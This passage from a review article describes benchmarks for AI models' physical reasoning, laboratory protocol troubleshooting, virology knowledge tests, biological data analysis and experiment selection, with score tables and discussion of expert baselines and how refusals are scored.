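The orbit transformers were trained only on coordinates. A language model is also trained on textbook explanations of Newton's law, and it can state the law and write a program that applies it. Neither an orbit transformer's failure nor its success with a two-position memory would therefore show whether a language model has learned the law. But the orbit results do show that a network can predict sequences almost perfectly without learning a law that it can apply to other tasks, and this lesson is relevant to language models too.

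Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now out of date. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the rest. The prompt didn't say that the values were forces, but a model could have solved the task by noticing that each value times the squared distance gives the same number. Most of the estimates were poor. The test covered only five solar systems. Some errors may also come from tedious arithmetic, because a model had to write out hundreds of values for each system.

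Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*. They gave it the positions of three masses joined by springs, written as text, and had it predict where the third mass would go. Its predictions improved as they increased the history from 32 to 512 time steps. Some of its internal values correlated with the system's kinetic and potential energy, although the history contained only positions. These correlations were strongest in the middle layers, and they were stronger in larger models from the same family.

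Song and colleagues then estimated how much each number in the model's internal activity contributed to the predicted digits. In successful predictions, the numbers in the middle layers that tracked energy most closely also tended to contribute most. This pattern was weak or absent in failed predictions. This suggests that the model computes something like energy when it forecasts motion, but the evidence is weaker than an intervention would provide because the researchers did not change the activity. In all the failed predictions, the model's output became nearly constant, so the result may not hold for other kinds of error.

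### From the image encoder to the answer

*Pixels to Principles* tested models on GRASP, a set of simulated videos of simple events, such as a ball that drops to the floor or stops in mid-air. People judge about 80% of these correctly. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 53.7%, and the largest Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 2.5 models did about as well. Because these scores were near chance, the study then looked for the point at which the models failed.

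The models could recognise much of what was in the videos. On questions about colour, shape, movement and direction, the largest Qwen model averaged 99.7% when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers, and 83.7% when it generated answers freely.

When trained to separate possible from impossible events, probes on the image encoder (the part that processes the video) reached 85.0% for InternVL 2.5 (78B), 80.2% for LLaVA-OneVision (0.5B) and 70.8% for Qwen 2.5 VL (7B). In all nine models, probes on the last layer of the language part did worse than probes on the encoder, even when the prompt explained what makes each kind of event impossible. Some of the information therefore seems to be lost between the encoder and the last layer, and the models use little of the rest when they answer.

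The probe results may overstate how much physical information the encoders contain. The probes were small neural networks with 512 hidden units, although the paper calls them linear, and it reports no control task. The videos came from only 16 scenes, and the encoder's activity formed clear clusters by scene, so a probe could have learned a separate visual cue for each one. In the language part, the researchers tested only the last layer, which mostly prepares the next word, and earlier layers may have held more physical information. On the harder IntPhys 2 videos, even the probes on the encoders performed at chance level, so a loss of information between the encoder and the language part can't explain the failures there.

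### Separate components for physical reasoning

If language models reason about the physical world with dedicated parts of the network, disabling those parts should damage physical reasoning more than other abilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks that covered language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning.

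Each task consists of pairs of questions that differ in one detail and have different answers. In one physical pair, the surface is either a calm lake, which reflects sunlight, or ploughed earth, which absorbs it. The researchers scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two questions by the estimated effect on the answer of a small change in that neuron. They then compared the top-scoring 0.1% of neurons across tasks. Tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different areas.

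Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by replacing each neuron's activity with its value from the other question in the pair. The table shows how much this lowered accuracy on other tasks.

| Area of the replaced neurons | Drop in the same area | Drop in other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
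| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The neurons for physical reasoning are therefore partly specialised, though they affect other areas more than any other group does. They could hold a method for predicting events or just a large store of facts about materials and objects, since either would produce these results. Shared vocabulary is a less likely explanation. GPT-2, an old model, represents the meanings of physical and social words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. It showed a division between language and reasoning but not between the three kinds of reasoning. When Han and colleagues disabled the physical-reasoning neurons in the newer models, the models still wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions.

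## Finding faults in laboratory protocols

A laboratory protocol is a series of physical steps, each of which changes the material that the next step starts from. When an experiment fails, a scientist has to reason backwards from the result to the step that caused the failure. To test whether language models can do this, researchers alter a working protocol or describe a failed experiment, then ask the model to identify the fault or suggest a fix.

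### How testers hide a fault

The task is like finding the mistake in a bread recipe. Suppose the recipe says to knead the dough, let it rise for an hour, shape it into a loaf, let it rise for another 45 minutes and bake it at 230°C. A tester deletes the second rise and adds that the bread came out dense and split along one side. The model has to work out that the loaf went into the oven too early.

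Protocols can have faults other than a missing step. *LabCompiler* (2026) has 500 altered biology protocols for each of four kinds of fault. The table shows what each kind would look like in a bread recipe.

| Kind of fault | Equivalent in the bread recipe |
|---|---|
| Replaced quantity or ingredient | An oven at 130°C instead of 230°C |
| Deleted step | No second rise |
| Steps that contradict each other | Shape two small loaves, then bake one large one |
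| Ambiguous instruction | "Bake until done" |

A multiple-choice question might offer four fixes for a recipe that produces a dense loaf: let the shaped loaf rise, halve the salt, add less water or lower the oven temperature. A model could choose the first answer by guessing, or because most bread recipes include that step, without connecting the missing rise to the dense loaf.

An open question takes these hints away. Old yeast, too little kneading and a cold kitchen can all make bread dense, so the model has to find the cause that fits this recipe. Open answers are also harder to grade, because "wait until the loaf has puffed up" is as good as "let it rise for 45 minutes". A model might also list five possible causes and get credit because one is right. To prevent this, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) tells models to return only one important error.

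In both formats, a model that has memorized the original protocol can report whatever has changed, even if it can't predict how the change would affect the result. Test designers can guard against this by adding harmless changes, such as replacing a glass bowl with a metal one in a bread recipe, or by using unpublished protocols.

### ProtocolQA

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from 2024. Its questions alter or omit steps in published protocols, describe the result and offer a choice of corrections. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require short answers instead of multiple choice. It also gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience.

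OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a median expert score of 42% and an "expert consensus" of 54%. Every model in the card scored below both, and o3 scored highest. When models could search the web, OpenAI blocked certain sites and reviewed suspicious searches for cheating.

Newer models have done little better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 43.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The scores differ by about two questions, and both are close to the median expert's.

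The meaning of the 54% is less clear. A consensus score uses the experts' most common answer to each question, which usually removes some individual mistakes. In the two 2026 cards, the same 54% is instead the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, who does better than about 80% of the others. These measures can differ a lot. On another OpenAI test, with 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, the consensus score was 80% and the 80th-percentile score was 63%. The median is therefore the safer comparison for ProtocolQA.

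If 54% is the experts' consensus score, their most common answer was wrong on nearly half of the questions. Some of those questions probably have more than one reasonable fix, but a model gets credit only for the one in the answer key. This could partly explain why scores have stalled.

Laurent and colleagues have since written a harder version, ProtocolQA2, with 125 open-ended questions. The protocols are longer, some are unpublished, and some questions require the model to find the error in a document such as a PDF. Across the task types that LAB-Bench and LABBench2 share, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open-ended answers and more realistic material, but they changed both at once, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

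### Harmless changes and unpublished protocols

BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) tests whether a model can find the mistake in a protocol that would make the experiment fail. The protocols also contain harmless changes, so a model can't find the mistake just by comparing the protocol with the original. The protocols cover 11 common techniques, and a language model grades the open-ended answers.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four models that anyone can download. The best, gpt-oss-120b, scored 25.0%, and the others scored between 12.5% and 17.7%. None of them was among the leading models of 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what the strongest systems can do.

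OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench uses protocols that aren't available online. Scientists wrote out procedures they had used in their own laboratories, and if a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They wrote three questions for each of the 52 protocols. Each question included a realistic mistake and the failed result it would cause. Twelve other experts answered the questions, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. In August 2025, every model OpenAI tested scored below this, but GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 48.0% and GPT-6 Astra 48.4%.

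Both models therefore did slightly better on unpublished protocols than on the published ones in ProtocolQA. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but this result is hard to explain if the models mainly compare a faulty protocol with a remembered original. They must be able to use more general knowledge of what each step does, or at least of what usually goes wrong.

The experts' scores changed much more between the two tests. If 54% on ProtocolQA is also an 80th-percentile score, strong experts scored about 18 points lower on TroubleshootingBench. They probably lacked tacit knowledge (know-how that is gained through practice and hard to write down) of procedures from other laboratories. A model that beats them has done better than scientists working outside their own routines, which is easier than beating someone who uses the protocol every week.

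OpenAI believes TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer separate good models from better ones. Models still miss half of the questions, so saturation would be odd unless many of the questions they miss have disputed answers or leave out something essential. OpenAI noted in its July card that GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5, but that the difference could be noise.

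### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known comparison between models and laboratory experts is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, and the designers excluded openly hazardous material. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. To get credit, a model must select every true statement and no false ones.

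This is a strict rule. As with CritPt's grouped yes-or-no questions, lucky guesses are rare. Partial knowledge earns little too. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all n statements right is

P = q<sup>n</sup>.

When a question has seven statements, a person who judges about 80% of statements correctly would get full credit on only 21% of the questions, while someone who judges about 92% correctly would get full credit on 56%. A large gap between two scores can therefore come from a fairly modest difference in knowledge.

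The original study recruited 36 expert virologists, who answered questions in their own specialties and could use the internet. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short announcement of the test, reports that the experts averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8%. It also reports that o3 outscored 94% of the experts when compared with each one on only the questions that expert had answered.

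### Two human baselines for one test

OpenAI's August 2025 card gives a human average of 40% on virology questions from SecureBio, while its July 2026 card uses the original study's figure of 22.1%. Both cards describe a set of 350 questions, so a change in the size of the set can't explain the gap.

A change in scoring is the most likely reason. The July 2026 card says it follows SecureBio's "preferred settings", under which an answer must be completely right. The 2025 card's section on the test doesn't give a scoring rule, but if that test allowed partial credit or had a single correct option, the same experts would have scored higher. This is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't explain the change in either card's section on the test.

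Question format can greatly affect scores. In results from Meta, four models scored between 70% and 77% on a private test of laboratory knowledge when each question had one right answer, but between 29% and 42% when several answers could be right. The questions also differed, so the format may not account for the whole gap.

The choice of questions has a much smaller effect on the expert average. Meta reports 22.0% for the 101 questions that need no image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and reports 21.1% for the other 107. A model that scores 45% is about twice as accurate as the experts by the strict baseline but only slightly more accurate by the 40% baseline. The second comparison is valid only if the model was scored by the same rule as that baseline.

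### Later models and SecureBio's other tests

SecureBio has written three more knowledge tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers standard laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. World-Class Bio has open-ended questions about things only a handful of specialists know.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of that model with OpenAI's biological-risk filters turned off. Without Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the model scored about 54% on the virology test and 60% on the molecular biology test. It did better than every human expert on all four tests. The table shows its best results and those of GPT-6 Astra, rounded to whole numbers. The expert scores for molecular biology and human pathogens come from Meta's report.

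| Test | Format | Experts | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 322 questions, several correct statements, some images | 22% | 54% | 58% |
| Molecular biology | 200 questions, several correct statements | 33% | 60% | – |
| Human pathogens | Text only, several correct statements | 31% | 68% | 66% |
| World-Class Bio | 96 open questions | – | 68% | 62% |

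GPT-6 Astra set a record on the virology test but did worse than its predecessor on World-Class Bio. OpenAI lists a score of 57.7% for Astra on a second version of the virology test, almost the same as on the first.

When a model is said to beat every expert, it is being compared with people who often answered only part of a test, usually in their own field. In its assessment of the earlier GPT-5.5, SecureBio notes that one expert outscored the model on World-Class Bio but had answered just two questions. Scores based on a few questions vary a lot by luck, which makes it harder for a model to beat every expert, so the small samples are unlikely to have created the models' lead.

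### Refusals

Refusals make the newest scores harder to read. OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions that could help with misuse, and GPT-6 Astra declined more often than earlier models on several of these tests. Suppose a model refuses 10 questions out of 100 and gets 54 of the others right. There are three ways to report the result:

- 54%, if refusals count as wrong.
- 60%, if the tester leaves out the refused questions, as SecureBio does in its scores for Astra.
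- 64%, if refusals count as right, which OpenAI uses as an upper bound.

The range can be wide. The table shows OpenAI's own results for Astra.

| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open questions | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Practical know-how, 60 multiple-choice questions | 63.3% | 90.0% |

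Astra scores higher than experts on the virology test and TroubleshootingBench whether or not refusals are counted. Its ProtocolQA score is below 54% in both cases. On the multiple-choice test, the expert consensus of 80% falls between Astra's two scores, so we can't tell whether Astra is able to answer more questions correctly than the group.

Scores that leave out refused questions can also mislead. The older Claude Opus 4 had the highest score on SecureBio's human-pathogen test, but it refused more than 90% of the questions. The few it answered may have been easier than the rest.

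### Changes that scientists really made

Most of these tests use invented faults, which may differ from the ones that occur in laboratories. LabCompiler therefore also includes protocols that student teams wrote for iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Experts found and corrected the students' mistakes.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 questions based on differences between published protocols and the versions that working scientists had adapted on Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work. Some require the model to check a plan, others to explain a result or find out what went wrong. The model gets the published protocol and access to the web.

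In the bread example, a baker might ask how to adapt the recipe for wholemeal flour. A good answer would say that the dough needs more water, and also that the loaf will rise less. Each such point has a weight w and earns a score s of 0, 1 or 2, and the total is

S = Σ w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> / (2 Σ w<sub>i</sub>).

If the water has a weight of 3 and the smaller rise has a weight of 1, an answer that fully covers only the water scores 6/8, or 75%. This scoring rewards a model for following the effects of a change through the later steps.

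Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Taking the best of ten attempts at each question would raise Claude Opus 5's score to about 75%, but only if someone could recognise the best answer. The models did better on questions that required them to draw conclusions from experimental evidence than on questions that depended on tacit knowledge, such as which of several workable approaches an expert would consider best.

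Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks, so the scores probably understate how well models handle routine adjustments. They didn't test human experts, so it's unclear how far 59.2% is from what a good scientist would achieve. The grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, was also one of the nine models tested, although a trial with another grader found no significant differences in scoring.

### What the tests leave out

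Real problems rarely come with a complete description. The person who wrote the bread question knew that the missing rise mattered, and included both the recipe and the split crust. A baker might say only that the bread was heavy, and the model would have to ask what the baker did, how the dough looked and how old the yeast was. In BenchBench-Protocol the model has to answer at once, and Sivakumar and colleagues think scores might improve if it could ask questions.

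Troubleshooting also involves choosing what to check. A baker who suspects the yeast can stir some into warm water with sugar and see within minutes whether it foams, while baking another loaf takes hours and may not reveal the cause. A test question with a single correct answer doesn't measure whether a model would choose the quicker check or change its diagnosis if that check ruled it out. Laurent and colleagues say that LABBench2 simplifies parts of research such as ambiguous goals and repeated attempts over days or weeks. SecureBio's experts held long technical conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and judged that its work still needed human input.

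The tests also don't involve any hands-on work. An experiment can fail even when its protocol is correct, because someone makes a mistake carrying it out or the equipment is inaccurate. TroubleshootingBench comes closest to covering such failures, since its questions include mistakes in how someone carried out a step. But the questions describe the mistake, and a person who makes one in the lab often doesn't notice it and so can't report it to the model.

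## Interpreting biological data and choosing experiments

In protocol tests, the model reads a written description of the failed experiment. A biologist usually starts with less information, such as a folder of instrument readings and a few unclear images, and has to decide what they mean and what to do next. Several tests from 2026 give models this kind of task.

### From facts to data and decisions

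Suppose a grower's tomato plants have yellow leaves. A factual question might be which nutrient shortages turn leaves yellow, and any gardening book has the answer. A data question provides each plant's harvest weight, with and without fertiliser, and the model has to work out whether the fertiliser helped. A decision question is what the grower should test next.

Models now correctly answer nearly all the factual questions on science tests. OpenAI reports that scores on GPQA, a science test written by experts, rose from 39% for GPT-4 in November 2023 to 92% for GPT-5.2 two years later. When FutureHouse released its LAB-Bench tasks, most science tests measured knowledge rather than the ability to do research, according to *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024). *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) adds that many of the biology tests that went beyond recall covered only routine procedures or a single step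 of an analysis.

Data analyses and choices of experiment are harder to grade than factual answers, because two good biologists may analyse the same data differently or prefer different experiments. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that biology is harder to measure than fields such as mathematics and physics. Test designers have tried expert-written checklists, simulated data, records of what a laboratory actually decided, and unpublished results.

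### LifeSciBench

OpenAI designed the tasks in LifeSciBench to resemble requests that a scientist might send to a knowledgeable colleague. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), 173 scientists from the biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries wrote the 750 tasks, which include judging conflicting evidence and planning experiments. The model must use at least one file or web page, such as a figure, a table or a set of DNA sequences, in 53% of the tasks.

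Each task has its own checklist, with 25 criteria on average, and a model passes if it earns at least 70% of the credit. OpenAI tested five models, and its own biology model, GPT-Rosalind, did best. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes the 5.5 version of that model as GPT-5.5 with further training.

| Tasks | GPT-5.5, pass rate | GPT-Rosalind, pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25.7% | 36.1% |
| Text only | 29.9% | 45.1% |
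| With files or web links | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| Applying laboratory findings to patients | 36.8% | 57.7% |
| Scientific communication (9 tasks) | 56.3% | 71.1% |

Both models did worse when they had to work with files. OpenAI found that models had trouble extracting information from complex figures and large sequence files and using it in the final answer. However, the tasks with files were not the same as those without, so they may also be harder in other ways. SeePhys Pro made a cleaner comparison by presenting the same physics problems as text and as pictures.

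Comparing the two models is more informative because both did the same tasks. GPT-Rosalind's pass rate was 15.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's on text-only tasks, but only 6.2 points higher on tasks with files. Further training in biology seems to have improved the model's reasoning about evidence already described in text more than its ability to extract evidence from files.

GPT-Rosalind passed 14.8% of the tasks that require a numerical answer. OpenAI notes that these tasks leave little room for partial success, so stricter grading may explain some of the gap. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the credit on average but passed less than 20% of the time. The failed answers to these tasks typically identified relevant evidence but overlooked an important constraint, left a calculation incomplete or didn't reach a usable decision.

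*LifeSciBench*, the accompanying paper, reports that there were 171 tasks (22.8%) that no model passed. Some of these may be faulty, as some questions in Humanity's Last Exam were. OpenAI had 453 outside experts review the tasks, and in 96.5% of their ratings the experts agreed that a task was scientifically sound and answerable. Unless the reviewers missed many faults, most of the 171 tasks were too difficult for the models of the time.

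These scores date from June 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and, in October, introduced a newer biology model (*GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, 2026), so the best current models can probably score above 36.1%.

### Simulated data with known answers

GeneBench-Pro, also from OpenAI, uses simulated data to avoid disputes about the right answer. The designers choose the true size of an effect, generate measurements from it and check whether the model recovers the true size. *GeneBench-Pro* explains that with real data, experts could defend several analyses, so it might be unclear whether a model that gave an unexpected answer had failed.

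Interpreting biological data is difficult because early choices affect every later step. Suppose fertiliser raises the average tomato harvest from 4.0 kg to 5.0 kg per plant, and a grower weighs the harvests of 100 fertilised and 100 unfertilised plants on two scales. One scale reads 0.5 kg too low, and the grower uses it for 80 of the fertilised plants but only 20 of the others. The measured averages are 4.6 kg and 3.9 kg, so the fertiliser appears to add 0.7 kg. An analyst who compares only harvests weighed on the same scale gets the true figure, 1.0 kg. A model that doesn't check the scales could do all the arithmetic correctly and still get 0.7 kg.

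OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes 129 such problems from 10 areas of biology. The model has to explore the data, choose a method, revise it as it learns more and submit a final answer. In one sample problem from OpenAI's *Genebench-Pro के अंदर* (2026), a Hindi guide to the test, the model has to decide whether a drug would do more good than harm for patients with a particular change in their tumours' DNA. The names of the drug and its target are invented, so the model can't recall what happened in a real trial and has to use the data.

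Simulated data contain only the problems that their designers thought to include, while real data also contain unplanned ones. SpatialBench-Long, a test by the biology software company LatchBio, gives agents raw, real data about where genes are active in tissues such as tumours. The agents have to reach the right biological conclusion without being told which method to use. LatchBio's *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* reports that the best agents scored 11.1% on the test's 24 tasks. Some of the difficulty may come from ambiguity that simulated data avoid.

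### Routine laboratory data

BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released in November 2026, consists of 100 everyday tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that earlier tests often used charts and images selected for scientific papers. Scientists choose them partly for their clarity, so a model that reads them well may still struggle with routine lab results.

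The tasks come from real experiments at Ligo, an enzyme design company, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026). They include photographs of bacterial colonies, microscope images, instrument readings and gels, which separate pieces of DNA into bands by length. The model has to read the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. At a high reasoning effort setting, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released only about two months earlier, earned 43.8%.

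DeepTech describes two mistakes by GPT-6 Astra, only one of which came from misreading an image. In the first task, the model had to use a gel to pick a bacterial colony. It correctly distinguished two patterns of bands but matched them to the wrong samples, so it chose the wrong colony. In the second, it had to count the colonies in a photograph. It missed some and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high.

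Counting errors can also cancel out, like the mistakes in ChemPro's published solution. A model that missed 10 colonies and counted 10 empty spots would get the right total.

OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't make GPT-6 Astra reliable in a laboratory. It says models still need to improve at reading images, checking control samples and taking an experiment's circumstances into account.

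Scores on these new tests can also change for reasons other than the model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, originally scored 49.3% on MedChemBench, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026) lists it at 83.3%, only slightly below GPT-6.2 Astra's 84.5%. The questions, grading or test conditions must have changed, so comparing 49.3% with 84.5% would greatly exaggerate the progress between the two models.

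### Choosing the next experiment

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests whether agents can make the decisions that follow an analysis. It was developed by Gamow Labs, a company that produces biological data for AI developers, and is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. The test uses 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. The agent receives the records that existed at the time, but not the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and has to commit to a next step. Graders compare its answer with 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

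Five agents attempted each task once. The table shows the share of criteria they met, overall and for two of the ten skills that Reilly and colleagues distinguish.

| Agent | All 406 criteria | Core decision (23 criteria) | Experiment design (70 criteria) | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 52% | 3% | 5 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 43% | 9% | 35 min |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 30% | 0% | 14 min |
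| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 26% | 3% | 4.5 min |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 17% | 3% | 13 min |

Reilly and colleagues conclude that the agents interpret experiments well but don't choose well. Across all five agents, answers met 47% of the criteria that involved identifying what something is, such as what an instrument had measured, but 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

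The results are less clear-cut than this conclusion suggests. An agent that meets 47% of the easiest kind of criteria is hardly good at interpretation. GPT-6 Astra also met 52% of the criteria for core decisions, about the same share as for most interpretive skills. Its score fell sharply only on experiment design. Data-analysis tasks account for 261 of the criteria and design tasks for only 61, about as many as three tasks contain, so the finding about design may depend heavily on a few laboratory records.

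LifeSciBench doesn't show the same contrast. GPT-Rosalind passed 30.3% of the benchmark's analysis tasks and 30.7% of its design, optimisation and prediction tasks. The second category is broad enough that a model can do well in it without ranking experiments, so both tests' results may be accurate.

Two features of LabBench probably lower the scores. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an AI system could solve easily. The criteria also treat the laboratory's decision as correct, though another option may have been reasonable, or the laboratory may have chosen badly. Agents never passed 182 of the criteria (45%), and some of these could reflect one laboratory's habits. Gamow Labs sells tasks of this kind to AI developers, so it benefits from a finding that agents need them.

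### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

Reilly and colleagues checked whether the criteria were impossible to meet by choosing five core decisions that every agent had got wrong and adding one sentence to each task. The sentence pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without stating the answer. The model then made all five decisions correctly.

In one task, four compounds killed cells, and one of them also produced an unusually strong early signal inside the cells. Nobody had tested whether the signal helped to cause the deaths or just accompanied them. Four of the five agents proposed blocking the signal in some of the cells to see whether they still died, but they ranked this experiment second. With the added sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander," GPT-6 Astra's score on this task rose from 20% to 75%.

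In another task, the agents compared two ways of preparing DNA by the sizes of the resulting fragments. All five chose the method with the larger typical fragment and overlooked a large amount of DNA that had barely been cut. When given a hint to judge the whole range of sizes, GPT-6 Astra made the same choice as the laboratory.

This method can help show whether a model gave a wrong answer because it lacked the relevant knowledge or because it didn't apply it. A reminder to distinguish causes from bystanders should help little if the model doesn't know that a strong signal can accompany cell death without causing it, but it can be enough if the model knows this and failed to use it. The improvement is unlikely to be luck. Even with a one-in-five chance of getting each decision right, GPT-6 Astra would get all five right in only one of every 3,125 runs on average.

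However, the hints went beyond a reminder by identifying which consideration should decide the ranking. The agents that ranked the right test second had missed this, although they could already design the test. Knowing which consideration matters is much of what an experienced scientist contributes, so a model that has to be told still lacks part of the skill, even if it has all the biological facts it needs. To test whether the content of the hint caused the improvement, researchers could give the model an equally firm but irrelevant sentence and see whether its choices still improve.

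A correct decision also didn't fix the rest of the answer. In the DNA task, GPT-6 Astra's total score rose only from 35% to 40%. Hints worked less well in DominoBench, the test of chain reactions, where pointing out the decisive step helped only one of three models. The other two seem to have had trouble working out the result, while GPT-6 Astra in LabBench had trouble deciding what to consider.

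### When experiments are slow

Research also involves a series of decisions, each based on earlier results. In *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) had models design repeated experiments on simulated biological systems, because real experiments would take too much time, equipment and expertise. In most such simulations, an experiment uses few resources and gives immediate results, so wasting a few experiments does little harm.

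*SlowLab* (Feng, 2026) limits an agent's experiments to one simulated year and four greenhouse compartments. The agent decides when to plant a crop, how to control the climate and whether to stop a crop early, and it can take measurements while the plants grow. At the end, it recommends one climate policy, which a separate program scores in weather that the agent hasn't seen.

Three low-cost language models ran the greenhouse at 48 sites. Their recommendations were about as good as a standard setting that growers use, and clearly worse than those of Bayesian optimisation, which started from the same setting and improved on it. Bayesian optimisation is a statistical method that picks each test by estimating how well each untested option would do and how uncertain that estimate is.

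The agents planted all four compartments at the same time, waited, and then planted all four again. A grower who staggered the plantings could use the first crop's progress to choose the climate for the next. The agents took measurements during the season, but these never changed what they planted.

Feng also checked whether the agents had collected good evidence and misread it. Other methods analysed the same evidence, but their recommendations were not significantly better than the agents'. This suggests that the problem lay in where the agents started and which experiments they chose, rather than how they read the results. This comparison supports Reilly and colleagues' conclusion more directly than their own scores do, because it holds the evidence constant. But the agents used cheap models, and stronger ones might plan better. In tests with real laboratory equipment, models also have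 to account for instrument drift and sample variation.

### Predicting unpublished results

A scientist who can predict how experiments will turn out can skip the ones that aren't worth the time. Published experiments are a poor test of this ability because a model may have seen the results in training. CASP, a competition to predict the shapes of proteins, has long avoided this problem. It grades predictions against structures that nobody has published yet, as Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* notes.

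OpenAI's Bio-Probe applies the same idea to general biology. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, which OpenAI uses internally and calls exploratory. Seven academics supplied 21 results from experiments they did in 2025 or 2026 and have not shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

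Unpublished results are a stronger safeguard than rewording a question or changing its numbers, because the answer wasn't in any text the model could have learned from. Some clues remain, because a laboratory's earlier papers may show what it expects to find, and researchers tend to test ideas they already think are promising. If 15 of the 21 experiments supported the hypothesis, for example, a program that always predicted success would be right 71% of the time.

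The probabilities make it possible to measure confidence as well as accuracy. A common penalty is

(p − o)²,

where p is the estimated probability and o is 1 if the experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it didn't. A model that estimates 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 when the hypothesis succeeds and 0.64 when it fails. Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.25, so a useful model should average less than that.

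Twenty-one results are too few to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Someone who guessed by tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time. A model that got 15 right (71%) could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 86%, so a difference of two or three correct predictions between models would be weak evidence that one is more accurate. The results may also not be fully independent, since each academic supplied three on average and some may come from the same project.

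### Predicting how cells respond to genetic changes

Large experiments on genetic changes provide many more results to predict. Researchers switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. A model must predict the response to a change or combination of changes it hasn't seen.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with very simple baselines. Most of these models had learned from measurements of gene activity in huge numbers of cells, so they are not language models, though several use the same type of network. For a change to two genes at once, one baseline just adds up the separate effects:

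ŷ<sub>AB</sub> = y<sub>0</sub> + (y<sub>A</sub> − y<sub>0</sub>) + (y<sub>B</sub> − y<sub>0</sub>),

where y<sub>0</sub> is the normal activity of some gene, and y<sub>A</sub> and y<sub>B</sub> are its activity after each change alone. If the normal level is 10, and the two changes raise it to 14 and 13, the baseline predicts 17.

This formula can't predict that two genes will strengthen or cancel each other's effects, which is one of the main reasons to study them together, but none of the seven models beat it. For single genes they hadn't seen changed, the models also didn't consistently beat a baseline that predicted the average response to other changes.

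Without these baselines, the models could have looked successful. Most genes hardly respond to any one change, so a model that predicts almost no response will be close to the truth for most of them. Its errors will be concentrated in the few genes that do respond, which are usually the ones biologists want to know about.

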